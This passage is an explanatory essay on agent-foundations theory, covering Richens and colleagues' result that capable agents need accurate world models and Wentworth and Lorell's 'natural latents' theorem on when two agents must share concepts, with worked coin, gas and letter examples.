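The states in these theorems can be coarse descriptions of the world. If all of an agent's goals concern how many gas molecules are in each of two chambers, and that count is informationally closed, the agent must learn how the count changes but can ignore which molecules are where. Richens and colleagues' theorem then applies to the coarse states, and the agent needs an accurate model of only those.

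The theorems also limit what an agent much smaller than its world can do. Such an agent can't hold an accurate model of every detail, so it must do badly at some long goals. Richens and colleagues similarly conclude that training an artificial agent to succeed at a wide range of tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world where it will act.

### Would different agents keep the same details?

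Two agents with similar goals might still divide up the world differently. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when an agent can be sure that its concepts are also in another agent's model. They treat a concept as a latent variable, which an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe.

Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, is that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common. The second, redundancy, is that either part alone determines Λ.

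Suppose someone writes two unrelated letters on paper of the same colour. The colour is a natural latent, because we can learn it from either letter, and once we know it, we can learn nothing more about one letter from the other. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an approximate example. We can estimate it precisely from any reasonably large part of the gas, and given the temperature, the detailed motions in two well-separated parts are nearly independent.

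Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, X₁ and X₂ each determine it, so it is information they share. Bob's latent accounts for everything they share, so it determines hers. For the converse, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent. Alice's latent is a function of his in both cases only if X₁ alone determines it and X₂ alone does too, which is the redundancy condition.

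The theorem also holds approximately. If Bob's latent fails mediation by *a* bits and Alice's fails redundancy by *b* bits, Bob's leaves at most *a* + 2*b* bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In one example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000. On average, the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, so knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

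Natural latents don't always exist. If two fair coins match 75% of the time, neither coin determines anything about the other with certainty, so no variable can satisfy both conditions exactly. With many parts, the proven error bounds also become loose, although grouping the parts into two large halves often helps. For the bias of a die, Wentworth and Lorell group the rolls into the first 500 and the last 500.

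The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is more restrictive for agents with limited memory. A bacterium and a chemist don't predict the same things about a drop of sugar solution, so the theorem doesn't imply that they share any concepts. The theorem also requires the agents to agree on how to divide what they observe into parts. Two agents that simplify differently may fail either requirement.

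Even when the theorem applies, Bob's latent may contain a lot besides Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell argue that agents short of memory will often settle on the natural latent itself, because it is the smallest variable that explains what the parts have in common. They offer this as an intuition, which is plausible but unproved. Nayebi proves a related result under stricter assumptions. If two agents face the same tests, have regret approaching zero, and keep only the distinctions the tests require, then their memories must divide up histories in the same way, apart from the labels.

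Neither result implies that agents with different goals need to keep the same details. Someone who sorts letters by the colour of their paper must notice that colour, while someone who only answers the letters can ignore it, even though the colour is a natural latent for both.
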